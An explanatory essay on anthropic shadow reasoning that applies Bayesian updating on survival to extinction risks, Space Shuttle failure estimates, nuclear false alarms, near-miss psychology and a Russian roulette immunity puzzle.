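Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think these extreme versions are implausible. With an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in 500 million (they put it at one in 200 million). If the chance of developing science within a few thousand years was even slightly higher than that, most observers would be people who developed it early, and a long record like ours would be unusual. A high risk can therefore explain our record only if we are almost certain that science could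 not have come early. The archaeological evidence doesn't support such certainty. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups could be more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timing of human development was probably not fixed.

Other species provide a check that depends much less on our own luck, since the extinction of some ancient mammal had little effect on whether people would ever do science. The highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or an annual risk of about 1 in 560,000 for a typical species. Species in the human family last about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps, though *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years,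 or one every 30 million years. All these rates are below even the limit of 1 in 87,000.

Supervolcanoes are the hardest case because, by one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, which would be too often if each threatened to end humanity. But the eruption of Toba, the largest in two million years, may have done much less damage than the estimate of a thousand survivors suggests. People in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great ape species show no sign of a population crash at the time. If humanity had survived only by a fluke, we would expect more of its relatives to have suffered.

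None of this applies to new dangers. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If only one in a thousand nuclear wars would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the weakest limit in the table.

### What the corrections leave out

Thomas thinks neither correction was needed, and argues that both papers leave out some of the evidence. Observers are more likely to appear where disasters are rare, so their appearance is evidence of safety. Both papers take that appearance as given and use only the other evidence.

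Let T be the time our species will last and t its present age. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated P(T ≥ t | T ≥ S, μ), which has the appearance of observers on the right of the bar, where Sober put the prisoner's survival. We know that our species has lasted until now and that observers have already appeared. Natural disasters don't affect how fast people develop, so the probability of both facts together is

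P(T ≥ t and S ≤ t | μ) = P(S ≤ t) × e^(−μt).

The first factor is the same for every μ, so it cancels when we compare one risk with another, leaving e^(−μt), the likelihood before any correction. This holds for all four models, including the one with a fixed time. In that model, we learn nothing about the risk from the length of the record once we know that observers appeared, but at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the chance that observers would appear at all was only one in 500 million.

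A numerical example from the first model shows the cancellation. Suppose observers take a million years to appear on average, and compare an annual risk of 1 in 14,500 with one of 1 in 100 million. Without any correction, 200,000 years of survival favours the lower risk by about a million to one. The correction makes this evidence 13.5 times weaker. But the appearance of observers favours the lower risk by 69 to 1, because a species has a 99% chance of producing observers before it dies out if the risk is low, and a 1.4% chance if it is high. Their having appeared by now favours the higher risk by 5.1 to 1, because among species that last 200,000 years and produce observers at some time, 94% have already done so if the risk is high, but only 18% if it is low. Since 13.5 × 5.1 is about 69, the three adjustments cancel and the odds return to about a million to one.

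The same thing happens with vacuum decay. Let A(τ) be the probability that the Earth ever produces observers if the typical time between disasters is τ. Let f be the probability that it forms when it did, if no disaster comes first, and g the probability that observers then take as long as they did. In billions of years, these two times add up to about 13.7, the age of the universe. *Given* that observers appear, the probability of our history is

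f × g × e^(−13.7/τ) / A(τ).

Tegmark and Bostrom's method relies on probabilities of this kind. To include the evidence that observers appeared, we multiply by A(τ), which cancels the A(τ) below the line. Since f and g don't depend on τ, only e^(−13.7/τ) matters, which is simply the chance that a region of space stays intact until today. Thomas finds that this chance falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5 billion years. The same formula gives the other limits in the last column:

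| Confidence | Limit on τ from the Earth's late formation | Limit on τ if survival counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

Neither column gives the probability that τ is above the limit, because that probability also depends on the prior. Someone with excellent reasons from physics to expect fast decay could still be worried after either calculation.

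Thomas's version needs fewer assumptions about astronomy, because it doesn't use the history of planet formation. But it depends on his view of how to match beliefs to chances, and one of his best arguments for that view doesn't work for vacuum decay. The argument is that we should agree with a safe observer, such as a Martian who could watch a supervolcano end life on Earth. A bubble of decayed vacuum would destroy Mars too, so there is no such observer. A critic could say that our survival should not count as evidence about exactly this kind of danger.

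That critic can still use the cautious methods. If she compares herself only with observers who exist, in a universe so large that some were bound to, she has to leave out A(τ). The Earth's late formation is still evidence that τ is probably above 2.5 billion years, a limit weaker than Thomas's by less than a factor of two. For human extinction, her limits are also within a factor of two of the uncorrected ones, provided that observers could have appeared early. If she insists that observers need a fixed time to appear, she can use the record of other mammals instead. In both cases, the disputed evidence would only have made the danger look smaller, so she can be reassured without it.

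Turchin objects that the possibility of early observers doesn't help, because he counts only people who can understand the idea of an anthropic shadow, and they have existed for about fifty years. But the possibility of early observers limits the correction even though none appeared. His definition also creates the kind of narrow reference class that produced the shadow in the case of a hundred planets.

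### The overinflated balloon

Turchin also argues that if we are here only because a long-overdue disaster has not yet happened, a small human action might be enough to set it off. He calls this anthropic fragility, and compares the Earth to an overinflated balloon, which may last a while if nobody touches it but will burst at the prick of a pin. This argument would matter even if natural disasters were rare enough to ignore.

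It applies only to dangers where some pressure has been building up, disaster follows at a threshold, and people can push the Earth towards that threshold without knowing where it is. Asteroids don't qualify, because hardly anything we do makes a large impact more likely. Turchin's main example is the climate. Some models suggest that an Earth-like planet can tip into a "moist greenhouse", tens of degrees hotter than today, which he assumes would kill everyone.

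He illustrates the idea with an imaginary nuclear reactor in the Earth's core that has an even chance of exploding in any 100 million years. The Earth would have had about one chance in 35 trillion of lasting 4.5 billion years. Its inhabitants could still expect many millions of years more, plenty of time to settle other planets. But if they sent a nuclear-powered probe to the core, the extra fuel might make the reactor explode at once.

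The example combines two kinds of danger, one that is purely random and one that builds up over time. If the reactor explodes purely at random, its chance of exploding tomorrow is the same as it was a billion years ago, and the long time without an explosion doesn't make it more sensitive to a probe. Vacuum decay is like this in the model Tegmark and Bostrom used. Only a danger that builds up can become more sensitive with time, and for that kind we have to ask how much survivors can learn.

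Suppose half of all balloons are weak and burst at a random volume between 0 and 10 litres, while the other half are strong and burst at a random volume between 0 and 100 litres. You pick one and inflate it to 9 litres, and it doesn't burst. How likely is it to burst before it reaches 10 litres?

A weak balloon had a 10% chance of getting this far, and a strong one had a 91% chance, so there is about a 10% chance that yours is weak. A weak balloon is now certain to burst in the next litre, while a strong one has a 1 in 91 chance of bursting. Your balloon's total risk in the next litre is therefore about 11%, compared with 5.5% in the first. So Turchin is right that something can survive for a long time and be in more danger than ever. Laplace's rule doesn't apply here because the hazard isn't constant.

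But this has nothing to do with a selection effect, since the risk is 11% whether or not a burst would kill you. Believing in the shadow would make you overestimate a risk that is reasonable to worry about, because you would refuse to count the balloon's survival as evidence. You would then still think the balloon equally likely to be weak or strong, and put the risk at just over 50%.

Turchin's estimate for the climate depends on the same step. The Earth has been as much as 15°C hotter than now without tipping into a moist greenhouse, which would be about 45°C hotter, so a naive observer would put the threshold between 15°C and 45°C of warming. Turchin argues that survivors should divide these figures by about ten, which puts the threshold between 1.5°C and 4.5°C.

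The factor of ten comes from assuming that our past survival was very lucky. A reader showed how much this assumption matters. Suppose that each extra degree is equally likely to push the climate past its threshold, and that the Earth has already survived being 18°C hotter. If it had one chance in a thousand of surviving that, we should expect the threshold to be about 2.6°C above today's temperature. If it had an even chance, we should expect about 26°C. Turchin replied that one in a thousand seemed reasonable, though he admitted the figure is hard to estimate. But the Earth's survival was 500 times as probable under the second assumption as under the first, so we would need strong independent evidence to believe the first.

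Turchin replies that every planet that can produce intelligent life may be dangerous, in which case our survival can't be evidence that we live on a safe one. Or safe planets may exist but be very rare. In his example, 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving, and ten are sure to survive. About 100 of the first kind and all ten of the second survive, so 91% of the surviving planets were lucky. This agrees with Bayes's rule. Survival is evidence of safety, but 99.9% of the planets were dangerous to begin with, and the evidence is too weak to outweigh that prior. Whether real planets are like this is a question for climate science. Turchin cites a computer model by Toby Tyrrell in which chance helped determine whether Earth-like planets stayed habitable. He also accepts that extreme cases, such as a vacuum that decays every 10,000 years, are very unlikely, because far more observers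 would live where the vacuum is stable.

Turchin's better reasons for concern are that carbon dioxide is rising faster than it did in past warm periods, the Sun is brighter than it was, and there may be more frozen methane to release. Past warming is a poor guide if conditions have changed, and an outside observer whose own survival was never at stake would reach the same conclusion. Ordinary evidence can also make the danger look smaller. Turchin at first put the threshold for the moist greenhouse at 4°C above the pre-industrial temperature, citing a climate model. The same reader pointed out that the planet in that model started six degrees warmer than the Earth is now, and Turchin revised his figure to about 9°C or 10°C.

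New disturbances also raise a question about the limit of 10⁻¹² for accelerators, which assumes that cosmic rays have already caused equivalent collisions. Turchin cites the physicist Adrian Kent, who noticed that whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Earth keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, whereas two beams that meet head-on can create something that stays where it is. A tiny black hole that stayed in place would have more time to swallow matter. The difference matters much less for vacuum decay, since the bubble would spread at the speed of light however fast the particles that started it were moving.

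## The Space Shuttle and nuclear false alarms: learning from near misses

By Bayes's rule, escaping a danger should usually make people a little less afraid of it, but people often become much less afraid than the evidence warrants. The Space Shuttle is one of the best-documented cases. The National Research Council, which reviewed NASA's risk assessments, counted 24 successful flights before Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

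President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman, one of its members, asked why people at NASA disagreed so widely about the risk. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, and working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

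The 24 safe flights could not have justified the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 79% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000, so the record favours the lower risk by only 1.27 to 1. Someone who started with a uniform prior and knew nothing else about rockets would have put the risk on the 25th flight at 1 in 26. Feynman similarly argued that it would take an enormous number of flights to establish a risk of 1 in 100,000, and that a short run of successes shows only that the risk is probably less than one in the number of flights so far.

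Other rockets provided better evidence. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied all previous rocket flights and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two booster rockets, so its risk was twice that of a single rocket. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

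### Damage on flights that returned safely

Rubber rings sealed the joints in the boosters. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rings or blown past them, but the shuttles had returned safely. In a laboratory test, a ring failed only when engineers cut it one radius deep. The erosion on an earlier flight had reached a third of that depth, so officials considering whether Challenger was safe to fly claimed "a safety factor of three".

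Feynman thought this was a misuse of the term. If a new bridge carries its expected load and a crack goes a third of the way through a beam, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it hasn't collapsed, because its designers didn't intend the beam to crack at all. Nobody had designed the rings to erode either, and nobody understood why the erosion was worse on some flights. NASA had a formula for predicting it, but some of the measurements used to fit the formula were twice as high as the fitted curve. So there was little reason to be confident that the next flight wouldn't erode a ring three times as deeply.

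The officials' mistake was to count the safe return and ignore the damage. Suppose that with a sound design, 1 flight in 100 has an eroded ring, and all of these return safely. With a flawed design, half of all flights have an eroded ring, and one in ten of those ends in disaster. Erosion is then 50 times as likely if the design is flawed, and erosion followed by a safe return is still 45 times as likely.

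Feynman compared NASA officials to someone playing Russian roulette, for whom a first harmless shot "is little comfort for the next". The comparison is consistent with treating survival as evidence, because a player who doesn't know how many bullets the revolver holds should take a little comfort from one harmless shot.

A near miss can also disappear from the record if people change what counts as a failure. Turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines kept cracking. The American aviation regulator counted a crack as a failure, and it allowed an engine part to fly for only half as long as two samples had run without failing. NASA originally followed this rule. But about two thirds of the blade sets that ran beyond a certain time had cracks, and NASA eventually certified blades for that whole time. Some argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. Feynman noted that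 no engine had yet failed by that definition.

### What the risk had been

Twenty-five years later, NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimated how dangerous the early flights had been, using the agency's latest risk model and what it had learned from 30 years of flights. It found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell substantially only after accidents exposed those causes, and by the end of the program it was almost ten times lower than at the start.

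Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give her estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12. They also worked out what the estimate would have been without the lessons of the two accidents, Challenger and the loss of Columbia in 2003. These are the various figures for the chance of losing a shuttle on one flight:

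| Basis of the estimate | Risk per flight |
| --- | --- |
| NASA managers before the Challenger accident | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers before the accident | about 1 in 100 |
| Uniform prior and 24 safe flights | 1 in 26 |
| First flight in hindsight, without the lessons of the accidents | 1 in 42 |
| First flight in hindsight, with those lessons | 1 in 12 |
| Two losses in all 135 missions | 1 in 68 |

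If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 missions would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate fits the full record well, but it was probably too optimistic for the early flights. The space news site collectSPACE reported slightly higher figures from NASA's study, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those rates, NASA had about a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, and should have expected to lose two or three shuttles in the first 25.

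Hindsight may have inflated these estimates, since the model includes the causes of both accidents. The 1 in 42 estimate is less open to this objection, and it is still more than 2,000 times the managers' figure. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that by the time Challenger flew, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown. Some of the danger was therefore hard to see in advance, but engineers could inspect the erosion of the seals after every flight.

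The managers' mistake was not the result of an observation selection effect. They were on the ground, so they would have known about a loss on any of the first 24 flights as surely as they knew about the successes, and they did see the 25th flight fail. Even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow has no reason to apply it to them. They could have avoided their mistake by giving proper weight to evidence they already had.

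### How people choose after an escape

The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this mistake experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, students made daily decisions about operating a vehicle, with payoffs for the results. They could look up estimates of the damage its wheels might suffer. Everyone received data on past failures, but only one group also received a paragraph about near misses.

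Dillon and Tinsley argue that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they judge them as successes, and so feel safer. They distinguish the risk a person feels from the risk a statistician would calculate. A manager might accept the official probability of an accident and still take a bigger gamble after several near misses, in which case telling him the correct probability would not be enough to change his behaviour.

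In a later set of studies, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied why people are so often unprepared for known dangers such as hurricanes. They found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions afterwards. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. In the same researchers' work on floods and hurricanes, reported by Newswise, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

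Some reassurance after an escape is reasonable, so these results show a mistake only if people are reassured more than the evidence justifies. They probably are with hurricanes, because meteorologists have already recorded many storms, and one storm turning away from a town barely changes the estimate of where the next will go. An escape is more informative when the danger is new and nobody has a good estimate of it.

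People can also see the same escape as a disaster that almost happened. Researchers call a near miss "resilient" if it seems to show that things held up, and "vulnerable" if it seems to show how easily they could have gone wrong. In *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*, Dillon-Merrill writes that the kind of near miss is an important factor in whether a close call makes people more likely to evacuate next time. According to an article on the disaster-prevention site PreventionWeb, officials should not expect everyone to respond alike to the same facts about a coming hazard, because people judge those facts by their own past escapes.

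Some people may be more inclined to one view than the other. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire for measuring this tendency, which researchers developed using 21 initial questions and 298 people recruited online. Circumstances also matter. ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports a study, co-written by the business professor Peter Madsen, which found that people at NASA recognised near misses more often when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the project's importance.

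Near misses don't always go with complacency. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, found that the 106 who had had a close call on a farm in the past year tended to see farm work as more dangerous. The share reporting a high level of risk ranged from 78% for livestock to 91% for general risks to themselves. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because a survey can't separate the effect of a close call from the effect of doing dangerous work. Students who handle bulls every day will have more close calls and are right to think they face more risk.

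### Alarms of unknown lethality

It is harder to say how much people *should* learn from a near miss when nobody knows how likely it was to end in disaster. Jack, the survivor who studied supervolcanoes, knew what proportion of eruptions were fatal, but nobody knows this about false warnings of nuclear attack. We can at least count these warnings, because they have happened many times, whereas the Cold War considered as a whole is a single escape.

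Let r be the number of alarms per year and d the lethality, which is the chance that an alarm leads to disaster. If alarms happen at random at a constant rate, the probability of k alarms in T years, all of them survived, is proportional to

rᵏe^(−rT) × (1 − d)ᵏ.

The first factor depends only on the rate and is largest at k/T, the frequency people observed. The second depends only on the lethality. Jack could ignore the corresponding factor because he already knew the lethality, but survivors who don't know it can learn about it from this factor. The factor has the same form as the likelihood of surviving k steps, so with a uniform prior, Laplace's rule gives an expected lethality of 1/(k + 2) for the next alarm.

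Suppose a country has had eight alarms in 40 years and survived them all. The alarm rate is 0.2 per year and the expected lethality is 1/10, so the hazard is about 2% per year. Someone who refused to count survival as evidence would leave the lethality at its starting value of 1/2 and estimate the hazard at 10% per year.

The number of alarms makes little difference to this estimate. If the country had had 80 alarms in those 40 years, the rate would be ten times as high, but the expected lethality would fall to 1/82, giving a hazard of 2.4%. With only two alarms, the hazard would be 1.25%. For k alarms, the hazard is k/(k + 2) divided by the number of years, which is always less than 1/40 here. Someone who had never heard of the alarms and applied Laplace's rule to 40 years without a war would get 1/42, or 2.4%. A historian who discovers dozens of forgotten alarms therefore learns that alarms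 are common and usually harmless, but learns little about the total risk.

The prior matters much more. One way to describe a prior is to imagine that the agent has already seen a certain number of alarms, some fatal and some harmless. If a of these imaginary alarms were fatal and b were harmless, the expected lethality after k survived alarms is a/(a + b + k). The uniform prior is the case where a and b are both 1. After eight alarms in 40 years, different priors give these results:

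| Imaginary alarms in the prior | Lethality expected at first | Lethality expected after eight alarms | Hazard per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 fatal, 5 harmless | 50% | 28% | 5.6% |
| 1 fatal, 1 harmless | 50% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 1 fatal, 9 harmless | 10% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 1 fatal, 99 harmless | 1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The highest hazard is 30 times the lowest, although every agent in the table has the same record. The first two rows start from the same expected lethality and differ only in how firmly the agent believed it. Eight alarms are too few to settle the disagreement, so a better estimate requires other evidence.

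### How far each alarm got

The best place to look is inside the alarms themselves. Suppose an alarm can start a war only if three safeguards fail one after another, such as a computer check, a duty officer and a head of state. Each safeguard has the same unknown chance, f, of failing when an alarm reaches it, so the lethality is f³. If we start with a uniform prior over f, the expected lethality before the first alarm is 1/4. After eight alarms in 40 years, it depends heavily on what investigators find out:

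| What people know about the eight alarms | Expected lethality of the next alarm | Hazard per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first safeguard stopped all of them | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| None of them led to war | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| The last safeguard stopped all of them | 30% | 5.9% |

In the last row, the eight alarms tested the safeguards 24 times, and they failed 16 of those tests. People who learn this should be more worried than they were before the first alarm, even though they have survived all eight. They would be right to see a near miss in this case as a disaster that almost happened, whereas in the first row they would be right to see the alarms as signs of a sound system.

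The example exaggerates the difference if real safeguards have little in common. A head of state may be very careful even if the computers are unreliable. If each safeguard's chance of failing is unrelated to the others', and we start with a uniform prior for each, the expected lethality is 2.5% when the first safeguard stopped every alarm and 8.1% when the last one did. Which safeguard stopped the alarms still matters, but by a factor of about three instead of 65. Investigators therefore also need to know whether the safeguards share a weakness, such as dependence on the same radar.

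### Estimates from real alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses this kind of reasoning to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. Weather, a faulty computer chip, wild animals and training tapes loaded at the wrong time have set off such alarms. In the American system, a first warning leads to a meeting of officers called a Missile Display Conference. If a second kind of sensor seems to confirm the attack, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are highly confident that the attack is real, they bring in the president through a Missile Attack Conference.

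Most alarms end at the first stage. Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences each year, but never more than two second-stage conferences. No American alarm is known to have reached the third stage. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one comparable case, in 1995, when Russian leaders considered whether to respond to what turned out to be a Norwegian scientific rocket.

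Barrett and colleagues started with a uniform prior for the chance that leaders would launch once an alarm reached them. For calm times, they updated it on the Norwegian case, which gives an average of 1/3. They thought no past case was relevant to a crisis, so there they kept the uniform prior, with its average of 1/2. Combining these figures with the frequency of alarms and crises, they estimated the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war at 2% per year on average, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the average risk falls to 1% per year.

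The width of this range is more informative than its centre. The estimate for the last step in the model is based on one survived alarm at most, so it depends mostly on the assumed prior. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values. They also noticed that halving the number of alarms in their model would not halve the risk. With fewer survived alarms as evidence, the estimated chance of each alarm reaching the next stage is higher, much as the lethality rose in the invented example when the number of alarms fell.

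Barrett and colleagues checked their result against the absence of such a war in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012. If the risk had been above about 8% per year, the chance of getting through those years without one would have been less than 5%, which is some reason to reject any model with a higher average risk. They treated survival as ordinary evidence, making no adjustment for the possibility that a large war would have left nobody to do the calculation. Thomas's argument implies that no adjustment was needed.

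Two of them later took a different view of selection. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) cite Ćirković and colleagues and say that taking selection into account suggests a higher probability than the historical frequency does, but they don't calculate how much higher. The claim has the same weakness as the factor of 5.5 for supervolcanoes. They also give a much better reason for thinking the risk may be higher, which is that several incidents might have led to war if they had gone slightly differently. That would be evidence of danger even for an observer who was never at risk.

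Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. If we treat them all as survived alarms over the 72 years since the invention of nuclear weapons, the uniform prior gives a hazard of about 1.3% per year. But this counts a minor equipment fault the same as the Cuban missile crisis. Baum and colleagues declined to give a probability because that would require judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree. Some think many came very close, and others think none has since 1945.

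One of these disputes concerns a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis. American forces dropped depth charges to make it surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, the commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo for launch, and war was avoided only because another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Other accounts say that Arkhipov helped to calm Savitsky down but that the submarine was never close to firing. The last safeguard prevented a launch in the first version, while an earlier one did in the second. Historians could change the estimate of the risk considerably by settling which version is true, without finding any new incidents.

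Baum and colleagues also describe a model by Martin Hellman that divides the path to war into four steps. Hellman estimated from history that a dangerous event happens in about 6% of years and that a third of such events grow into a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He had no record for estimating the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, or the chance that this grows into full-scale war, so he tried values from 10% to 50% for each. Multiplying the steps gives a risk of between 0.02% and 0.5% per year from this kind of crisis alone. The range comes entirely from the last two steps, which nobody has observed, but Baum and colleagues point out that the first two are also uncertain because Hellman based them on only three events.

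Dividing the danger into steps is useful even when the total is this uncertain. Barrett and colleagues found that if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to recognise a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% per year. This comparison depends less on the prior than either figure does, because both figures include the unknown chance that a leader would launch.

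## The lucky player who has watched others die

NASA's officials had the record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and disregarded it because those rockets had carried no people. That was a poor reason, but anyone who estimates her own danger from what happened to others must assume that she faces the same danger they did. If she can assume this, their deaths largely make up for the fact that she can never observe her own.

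Suppose a woman has survived 114 rounds of Russian roulette without knowing how many bullets the gun holds. If she starts with a uniform prior and has no other evidence, she should put her chance of dying in the next round at 1 in 116. Now suppose she has also watched other people play 600 rounds at the same risk, 100 of which ended in a death. By Laplace's rule, all 714 rounds together give an estimate of 101/716, or about 14%. Her own survival lowers the estimate only slightly, and would lower it even less if she had watched more people play.

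*Learning Russian Roulette*, a post on LessWrong, considers a player who doubts that her hazard is the same as everyone else's.

### The immunity hypothesis

The revolver in the post has six chambers and one bullet. Someone offers the player a dollar to spin the cylinder, point the gun at her head and fire. She remembers doing this many times and always surviving. She also remembers many other people doing it, and about one in six of their rounds was fatal. She considers two hypotheses:

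- A: everyone has a 1/6 chance of dying in each round.
- B: everyone else has a 1/6 chance of dying in each round, but she always survives.

The deaths she has watched are equally probable under A and B, so they don't count against B, however many there are. She has a 5/6 chance of surviving each round under A and is certain to survive under B, so each round she survives multiplies the odds in favour of B by 1.2. If she first gave B one chance in a billion, B becomes more probable than A after about 114 rounds.

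She still shouldn't play for a dollar at that point, because her risk in the next round is about 8%. If she values her life at $10 million, a dollar justifies a risk of at most one in ten million, and she should refuse until she has survived 193 rounds. After that, by Bayes's rule, she should accept every time.

The post treats this as the wrong answer but points out that the usual theories don't prevent it. SIA doesn't change the answer because there is one of her under either hypothesis, and SSA doesn't change it if she is the only member of her reference class. Planning ahead doesn't help either, because if she knew beforehand that someone would force her to play 193 rounds, she would plan to continue afterwards.

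### What one in a billion means

Imagine a trillion players, of whom one in a billion really is immune. This is roughly what happens if they all keep playing:

| Rounds survived | Ordinary players alive | Immune players alive | Chance that a survivor is immune | Average risk in the next round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 16.7% |
| 50 | 110 million | 1,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 16.7% |
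| 100 | 12,100 | 1,000 | 7.6% | 15.4% |
| 114 | 940 | 1,000 | 52% | 8.1% |
| 150 | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.02% |

After 114 rounds, about as many players have survived by luck as are immune. With only a billion players, there would be about one of each. The survivors are calibrated, since each puts the risk in the next round at 8.1%, and about 157 of the 1,940 die in it. The ordinary players among them are too optimistic through no fault of their own, like the ten unlucky survivors among the twenty thousand agents. A reader of the post compared such a player to someone who correctly bets everything on four of a kind because the hand is so strong, then loses to a royal flush.

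An ordinary player is very unlikely to get this far, because to overcome a prior of one in a billion, she has to survive something she had only a one in a billion chance of surviving. This is true of any constant hazard. At 1 in 10,000 per day, she would need about 570 years to reach even odds, and her chance of lasting that long would again be about one in a billion. The post's author worried that a rational agent that survives long enough will eventually do something suicidal. That is correct for an agent that gives immunity any positive prior, but a mortal agent's chance of surviving long enough is about as small as that prior.

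So if it still seems mad to go on playing after 193 rounds, the prior of one in a billion is open to question. People often choose such a figure because it sounds tiny. But if it is the right prior for everyone alive to give their own immunity, about eight people in the world can't be killed by a revolver in this game. Someone who doesn't believe that should start with a lower prior.

### Lower priors

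Hypotheses that single out oneself may deserve an especially low prior. In *Pascal's Muggle*, an essay about claims of enormous power, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses two ways to penalise hypotheses. The first halves the prior for every bit of information needed to state the hypothesis. A 20-bit hypothesis then starts at about one in a million, which the roulette player would overcome in about 76 rounds. The second, from Robin Hanson, applies to hypotheses that put one person in control of a vast number of lives. Hardly anyone can be in that position, so each person should think it correspondingly improbable that she is.

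Hanson's reasoning also applies to immunity. If exactly one living person is immune, only one of eight billion people can be right to think she is the one. Counting bits gives the same penalty, because picking out one person from eight billion takes about 33 bits. A player certain that one person is immune would therefore need to survive about 125 rounds to think it is probably her. If she gave only a one-in-a-thousand chance that such a person exists, she would need to survive 163. Each further thousandfold drop in that chance adds about 38 rounds.

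A lower prior therefore delays the conclusion without preventing it, unless the prior is so low that no evidence could overcome it. Yudkowsky's essay shows the problem with a prior that low. A stranger asks for five dollars and promises to use his powers to save a googolplex of lives, a number written as 1 followed by a googol (10¹⁰⁰) zeros. The listener gives this a probability of one in a googolplex. The stranger then tears open the sky, and the listener still can't believe him, because it will always be more likely that a malfunction in her brain produced the evidence. A roulette player with a prior like this would never come to believe that she was immune, even if she was. After surviving a trillion rounds, she would still expect a 1/6 chance of death in the next one.

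### Refusing to count survival

The post considers letting the player predict her death without learning from her survival. Each hypothesis would assign some probability to an outcome called "death", but surviving would not lower her belief in hypotheses that had made death likely. The odds against immunity would then stay at a billion to one forever.

*Learning Russian Roulette* rejects this solution because the player would still learn nothing about her immunity from watching other people. She would avoid the wrong answer only because her prior was already right. The rule also prevents her from noticing ordinary protection. Suppose everyone in the world has to play, and exactly one gun has a broken firing pin. After 200 rounds, the person with that gun is alive, and there is only about one chance in a million that anyone else is. If she refuses to update, she will still think her gun almost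 certainly works, which is the same mistake as with the two guns.

### Knowing how the gun works

The most natural reason to reject B is that whether the gun fires depends on the bullet's position and the state of the mechanism, not on who is holding it. This is a better reason than any general rule about priors because the player can test it.

A real player would have plenty of other explanations for a long run of luck. A reader of the post put the chance that the gun was empty at one in a thousand, the chance that the player unconsciously turned it to avoid the bullet at one in ten thousand, and the chance that she was immune at one in 10¹⁵. With these priors, after surviving 114 rounds she should be about 91% sure that the gun is empty and give immunity about one chance in a trillion. Playing more rounds would not make immunity any more plausible relative to an empty gun, because she would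 be certain to survive in either case.

Other people's deaths are evidence against any explanation of the player's survival that would have protected them too. For example, if somebody else fires the same gun and dies, the gun wasn't empty. She can also test explanations that apply only to her. If she spins the cylinder herself and fires at a sandbag, and the gun goes off one time in six, her way of handling it isn't what saves her.

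The post's author replied that such tests can't rule out every version of immunity. Someone can add "but I survive for sure" to any hypothesis. Neither experiments nor other people's deaths count against the addition, and each round she survives counts in its favour. A similar theorem shows that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, grows sure that it will not die.

Most forms of immunity would still show up elsewhere. Another reader asked what would happen if the game made people sick instead of killing them, since there is no sharp line between life and death. A player who catches colds and bleeds when she cuts herself has good evidence that the laws of nature apply to her. B is compatible with this evidence only if those laws fail just when she would otherwise die. Suppose her tests lower her prior for B from one in a billion to one in 10¹⁵. She then needs about 190 rounds to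 reach even odds instead of 114, and an ordinary player has one chance in 10¹⁵ of surviving that many.

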